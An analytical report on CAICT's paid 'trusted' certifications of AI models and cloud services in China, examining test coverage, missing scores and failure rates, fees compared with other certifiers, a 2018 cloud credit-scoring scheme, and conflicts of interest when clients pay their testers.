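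CAICT's record is good, even though it was the best of only three in a comparison where the other two had largely stopped. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested nine multimodal and seven language models against various attacks. The next update, in May 2025, covered only hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Ding first thought the benchmark was shrinking, because the original version of April 2024 had also covered topics such as power-seeking. He later withdrew the criticism because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models.

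Even with regular updates, CAICT would have to repeat at least some of the same tests each time to show whether models are becoming safer overall. Readers can't tell this from the results if CAICT tests attacks in one quarter, hallucinations in the next and code after that. In its latest report, for example, CAICT puts the hallucination rate above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal ones, but these figures alone do not show whether the rates are rising or falling.

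### What the reader of a certificate cannot see

The largest gap in the public information is about failures. A reader could work out the pass rate for at least one batch of Trusted Cloud, but SenseTime's announcement does not include how many models entered the multimodal evaluation or what levels the others received. Reaching the top level ahead of 20 competitors would be more impressive than reaching it as the only entrant, but the certificate would look the same in both cases.

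Scores are usually missing too. Autohome's model "met the requirements" in four kinds of test, but the announcement does not show whether it passed easily or narrowly, or whether it was weaker on security than on cars. A business using the model for customers' financial data would care much more about its security than its performance on cars.

CAICT has a good reason not to publish all its test items, since developers could train their models on the answers. But outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are sensible. Publishing research on a test can open it to scrutiny. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included staff from CAICT and Alibaba, does this for a benchmark of factual knowledge about safety, but there is no sign that CAICT uses the benchmark for certificates.

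Even complete scores would be hard to compare with another institute's. CAICT acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on methods, data sets or measures for safety testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, also considers the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, in China and elsewhere.

It can also be unclear which version of a model was tested. SenseTime launched its Unified Large Model in January 2025 and SenseNova V6 in April. It announced that the Unified Large Model had received the Level 4+, but described the model's strengths using examples from V6, including the analysis of ten-minute videos. A reader could easily conclude that CAICT had tested V6, which may or may not be true. Autohome's certificate announcement does not give a version.

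The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handled this differently in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published 22 days after the model's release. The assessment names the exact model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and its release date, so readers know which model the conclusions concern. It also compares the model's abilities with those of named American models. CAISI was not certifying a product for its maker, so it had no client to please. But it was judging a model from a rival country, which is a reason to read its conclusions with some care.

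The version matters because AI models change quickly. An open-source model is a fixed set of files, so a test result still applies to those files. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it at any time without changing the product's name. Trusted Cloud certificates expired after a year, but the announcements for Autohome and SenseTime include no expiry date and no rule for what happens after an update. The certificates themselves may contain such terms.

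CAICT's own advice suggests that a certificate should lapse, or at least require a new test, when a company replaces the underlying model. In its 2026 safety report, CAICT tells companies to begin a new risk assessment whenever an AI system changes significantly, and it argues that fixed standards cannot keep up with models that develop so fast.

CAICT already monitors some AI services over time, as it did with cloud services. Between February and September 2025, it tracked DeepSeek-R1 on 11 Chinese platforms. The average share of successful requests rose from 87.01 to 99.36 percent, and the average wait for an answer to start fell from 3.07 to 1.02 seconds. CAICT listed the platforms but published only averages across them, so a customer could not identify the slow ones. It measured only reliability and speed, so the results would not show whether an update had made the model's answers less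 accurate or less safe.

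## Who pays, and what the certificate is used for

CAICT offers its trusted assessments to clients and also provides consulting for the same industries. In its 2021 catalogue, the entry for AI lists "trusted AI assessment and testing" along with advice on AI standards, policy and industrial planning. The entries for cloud computing and blockchain are similar. In its 2020 manual, CAICT offers AI companies commissioned tests, benchmarking and planning advice together.

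The manual is most explicit about big data products. A client could choose a test against CAICT's standard or a custom test designed by CAICT, and afterwards received a report and a pass certificate. CAICT presented these as a way for suppliers to prove what their products could do and for users to choose between products. The manual doesn't mention any product failing, though that may only be because it is a sales brochure.

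Neither document gives prices, and CAICT does not seem to publish a price list or report its income from testing. Companies normally pay for tests they commission, so the makers of AI products probably pay for most of their certificates. It is not known how much they pay, or whether CAICT ever waives the fee, for example to attract companies to a new assessment.

Sometimes CAICT's client is the buyer of a product rather than its maker. Between 2017 and 2019 CAICT completed six test projects for China Mobile on equipment for 5G networks, and by 2020 it was testing equipment for the operator's bulk purchases. China Mobile had good reason to want CAICT to find faults before it bought the equipment.

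The carmaker Changan, by contrast, hired CAICT to work on Changan's platform for connected cars. CAICT's laboratory built an automated test system, ran stress tests and helped to improve the platform's performance, and Changan named it one of its best suppliers. This work is not improper, and the manual does not mention a trusted certificate for the platform, but a laboratory would find it awkward to fail a product it had helped to improve.

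### Fees that other bodies publish

The legal duty to publish fees covers only approved certification bodies, so it probably does not apply to CAICT's assessments. CAICT's clients cannot look up the kind of fee information that other bodies publish.

BSI (2025), the Chinese arm of the British standards body, charges 11,000 yuan per auditor per day for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It also charges a non-refundable application fee and an annual fee, each 11,000 yuan. Under international rules, the number of days depends mainly on the client's size and complexity. These are published rates, but the parties settle the final price by negotiation or tender.

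The certification centre of CCID, another institute under MIIT, lists its charges in an undated price proposal (报价建议书) that cites a 2006 accreditation document. Grading an organisation with fewer than 50 developers for level 3 takes 15 assessor-days and costs between 52,500 and 75,000 yuan, depending on the assessors' seniority.

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state body, charges a fixed price for its basic qualification for companies that provide AI security services. According to its 2026 application guide, a company pays 21,000 yuan for the review and 15,000 yuan for three years of annual fees.

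In all these cases the organisation under review pays. CAICT has also worked for a third party, though not on a "trusted" label. Under a December 2025 contract, the industry bureau of Liuzhou, a city in Guangxi, is paying 2.498 million yuan to a consortium of CAICT and a technology company, China Comservice Zhongrui, to assess how far 435 local manufacturers have adopted digital technology.

| Assessment | Who pays | Price |
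|---|---|---|
| CAICT's trusted AI assessments | Probably the product's maker in most cases | Not published |
| BSI, ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation under review | 11,000 yuan a day, plus 11,000 to apply and 11,000 a year |
| CCID certification centre | The organisation under review | 3,500 or 5,000 yuan per assessor-day, plus 3,000 at the start and 2,000 a year |
| CNITSEC, AI security services, level 1 | The organisation under review | 36,000 yuan |
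| Liuzhou's digital assessment | The city | 2.498 million yuan for 435 firms |

The Liuzhou contract price averages about 5,740 yuan per firm, although it also covers training and reports on the city's whole programme. Zhongrui prepares the firms and visits them. CAICT then decides each firm's level and writes the report. The city pays Zhongrui, which passes on CAICT's share under a separate agreement, so the contract does not show how much CAICT earns.

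Having a government pay for the assessments, rather than the companies, removes one conflict of interest but may create another. Because the city pays CAICT, a factory in Liuzhou cannot withhold the fee if it dislikes its grade. But the city also has an interest in the grades, since it would look bad if many firms received low ones. It is a pilot city in a national programme, and the contract describes the assessments as a way to ensure that the firms meet the acceptance standards of the finance ministry and MIIT. CAICT must also help the city through the national evaluation.

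### Publicity, awards and procurement

For a supplier, the most visible benefit of a certificate is publicity. CAICT announces results at a conference, often together with prizes, and the winners advertise both. In 2018 China Telecom reported that 12 of its cloud products and solutions had passed Trusted Cloud assessments, and that it had won three of the conference's seven user awards. It described its top credit rating as an "authoritative endorsement" (权威背书).

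Four years later, China Telecom announced ten more certifications and five best-practice awards from CAICT in *2022可信云权威评估公布* (2022). At the same conference, the company and CAICT's cloud institute began joint research for a white paper on how state-owned enterprises adopt cloud services.

The number of labels also affects how useful each one is. In 2018, China Telecom's resource pools (groups of servers that share the work) in 12 provinces had the highest rating, five-star plus. By July 2022, more than 66 of its pools had it. The service may have improved, and the company had more pools for CAICT to assess. But once a large supplier has the top rating almost everywhere, the rating does little to help a buyer choose between large suppliers.

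The certificate could matter more to a supplier for procurement than for publicity. According to Huanqiu's report on the Trusted Cloud conference in July 2014, Wang Ying, who headed the finance ministry's procurement office, said that the certification was a useful reference for government purchases of cloud services. Wang Lida, director of the central government's procurement centre, told the conference that the certification had removed the greatest obstacle to the spread of cloud services by providing assurance of their security. The institute had also helped the centre prepare the plan and documents for a pilot scheme of cloud purchases.

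This was strong support, especially since the assessment's sixteen items mostly covered service promises rather than resistance to attack. But neither official said that a supplier needed the certificate to bid or would get extra points for it.

The certificate's effect on current tenders is also unclear and would depend on each tender's scoring rules. If a tender gave two points out of 100 for a CAICT certificate, those points could decide a close contest. Suppliers would then have to get the certificate to stay competitive, even if they thought buyers learned nothing new from it. A voluntary label can become compulsory in practice this way, but showing that this has happened would take evidence from actual tenders.

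By 2018 a new credit scheme for cloud companies provided a more direct channel. 栗 and colleagues wrote that its operators had recommended firms to the central procurement centre, the securities regulator and investors, and that credit was an important factor in deciding which firms to recommend. MIIT was also exploring fewer spot checks for companies with good credit.

### The credit score of 2018

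The scheme belonged to a self-regulation committee that CAICT had set up with 55 cloud companies. The committee scored each applicant out of 100, and 35 of those points depended on the star ratings of the applicant's cloud hosts. These ratings normally came from Trusted Cloud.

| Part of the score | Full marks | Lower marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with MIIT | 30: no bad record | 20: a past bad record; 10: on the list of bad operators | On the list of untrustworthy operators |
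| Self-regulation | 35: a model company or "escort member" of the committee | 25: signed the code and follows it; 15: has not signed, but is "aware" of self-regulation | All other cases |
| Cloud hosts | 35: five stars or more in at least half of its zones in China | 25: four stars in at least half; 15: three stars in at least half | All other cases |

A company with a clean record that had signed the code and had four-star hosts in half its zones would score 30 + 25 + 25 = 80. A company on the ministry's list of bad operators could also score 80, with 10 + 35 + 35, if it got full marks elsewhere and the committee let it keep its escort status. Most customers would care about the difference between these companies, but the total doesn't show it.

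It was also easy to keep a clean record. The committee counted only entries from 22 January 2018, and the first ratings covered the first half of that year, so a company had to avoid an entry for little more than five months. None of the 219 cloud companies with a national licence was on the first list of bad operators, which consisted of firms that had not filed an annual report.

The blue book lists 11 companies, all with the top rating, AAA. The committee had promoted all 11 to escort member after it found no real breach of the code. Under its own table, each should have received the full 35 points for self-regulation. Such a company with a clean record would score 90 if half its zones had four-star hosts, or 100 if half had five-star hosts.

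The committee did not publish the score needed for AAA or the names of companies with lower ratings. Baidu and China Unicom had also signed the code and had at least some hosts with four stars or more, but neither is on the AAA list. AAA may have required more than 80 points, or the two companies may have had too few rated zones or not applied.

CAICT organised the committee, ran the star ratings that supplied a third of the score, and employed the people who wrote the blue book. Companies could prove the quality of their hosts without CAICT's rating, but the rating was the obvious way to do it. The scheme favoured big suppliers, because years in operation and the number of machines counted towards the stars. 栗 and colleagues recommended more work on whether the rules were fair to small and medium-sized firms.

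### Whether a paid tester is a lenient one

A tester that depends on fees from the companies it tests has a reason to go easy on them. The CCID price list shows how this could happen without bribery. If an organisation fails, the centre loses little by refunding the 2,000 yuan registration fee, but it also loses the yearly follow-up visits, worth 17,500 to 25,000 yuan each for a small organisation at level 3. The centre promises to refuse gifts that could affect its impartiality, but that promise doesn't cover the ordinary fees, which it describes as the source of its finances.

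The best-known experiment on the problem took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories over two years, randomly assigning 233 to a new system and leaving the others under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

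Under the new system, each factory was assigned an auditor at random instead of choosing one, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the factories in it then reduced their pollution.

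The experiment shows that the arrangement between auditor and client can badly distort results. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checks together, so their results don't isolate how much of the distortion came from payment.

A factory in Gujarat could drop a strict auditor and hire a competitor, but an AI company can get CAICT's label only from CAICT. This makes it easier for CAICT to be strict. However, the law required the factories to have an audit, while an AI company can do without a label, so fewer would apply if CAICT failed most applicants.

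In the early years of Trusted Cloud, 18 of the 50 services in the third batch did not pass. Without a comparable figure for the AI evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether CAICT has become more lenient.

CAICT has a long-term interest in being strict to protect its reputation, because a certificate that every product can get soon becomes worthless. This protects buyers less in AI than in cloud services, because it depends on them finding out when a certified product is bad. They would notice a cloud service that keeps failing, but a company whose chatbot gives subtly wrong answers may not notice for months, and may then blame its own staff or data.

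Written standards also limit a tester's leeway, at least where they contain numbers. But the auditors in Gujarat got around a written pollution limit by reporting false readings. A standard helps much more if someone else can repeat the measurement, which is hard for AI tests whose questions have to stay secret.

Perhaps the most natural defence is that CAICT is state-owned, so it has no shareholders who want a profit. The central government also pays for some of its largest expenses. A tender notice for its new Beijing site puts the building contract at an estimated 2.45 billion yuan, all of it from central government investment.

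But a state institute may still depend on what it earns. The China Academy of Industrial Internet (中国工业互联网研究院), which like CAICT is under MIIT, expects 67.69 percent of its 2026 income to come from its own operations and only 4.44 percent from that year's state appropriation, according to its budget. Some of the operating income may come from government clients, and CAICT's own proportions could be quite different.

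The ministry, which owns CAICT, also has its own interest. Its chief engineer, Zhang Feng, told the 2014 conference that the trusted assessments were an effective way to promote the healthy development of China's cloud industry. A ministry that wants the industry to grow may value strict tests because they build confidence, but it would probably not welcome a long public list of failures.

The Gujarat results suggest a fairly cheap remedy that would leave the fees in place. CAICT could let another laboratory retest a random sample of certified products and publish how often the two laboratories' results agree.

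### Legal duties and rival schemes

A trusted certificate does not give an AI company permission to operate. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of services offered to the public must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if those services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A CAICT certificate does not exempt a company from these requirements and is not needed to meet them.

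A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), supports the filing process. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of safety risk and requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of all of them. Providers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful.

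CAICT did not help draft this national standard, though other state institutes and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek did. CAICT's own safety benchmark has a similar number of risk types, but that does not make the two tests interchangeable. Outside evaluators may use the national standard as a reference, so CAICT could test a model against it. A buyer would therefore need to check which standard was used for a certificate.

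CNITSEC competes more directly with CAICT for buyers' attention, although its new AI qualification is for companies that provide security services, not for AI products. Applicants for the lowest of its five levels must have at least four full-time certified security specialists and no failed projects in the previous two years. CNITSEC's staff review documents, interview the applicant's employees and watch them use their tools. A panel of experts then checks the conclusion.

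CNITSEC's guide includes many details missing from CAICT's public descriptions of its AI assessments: the price, the stages of the review, the normal limit of six months, the way to appeal, and CNITSEC's power to suspend or cancel a certificate. The applicant pays before the evaluation begins, so CNITSEC keeps the money whatever the result. It still has some reason to please its clients, because a company that keeps its qualification pays another 36,000 yuan at the next renewal.
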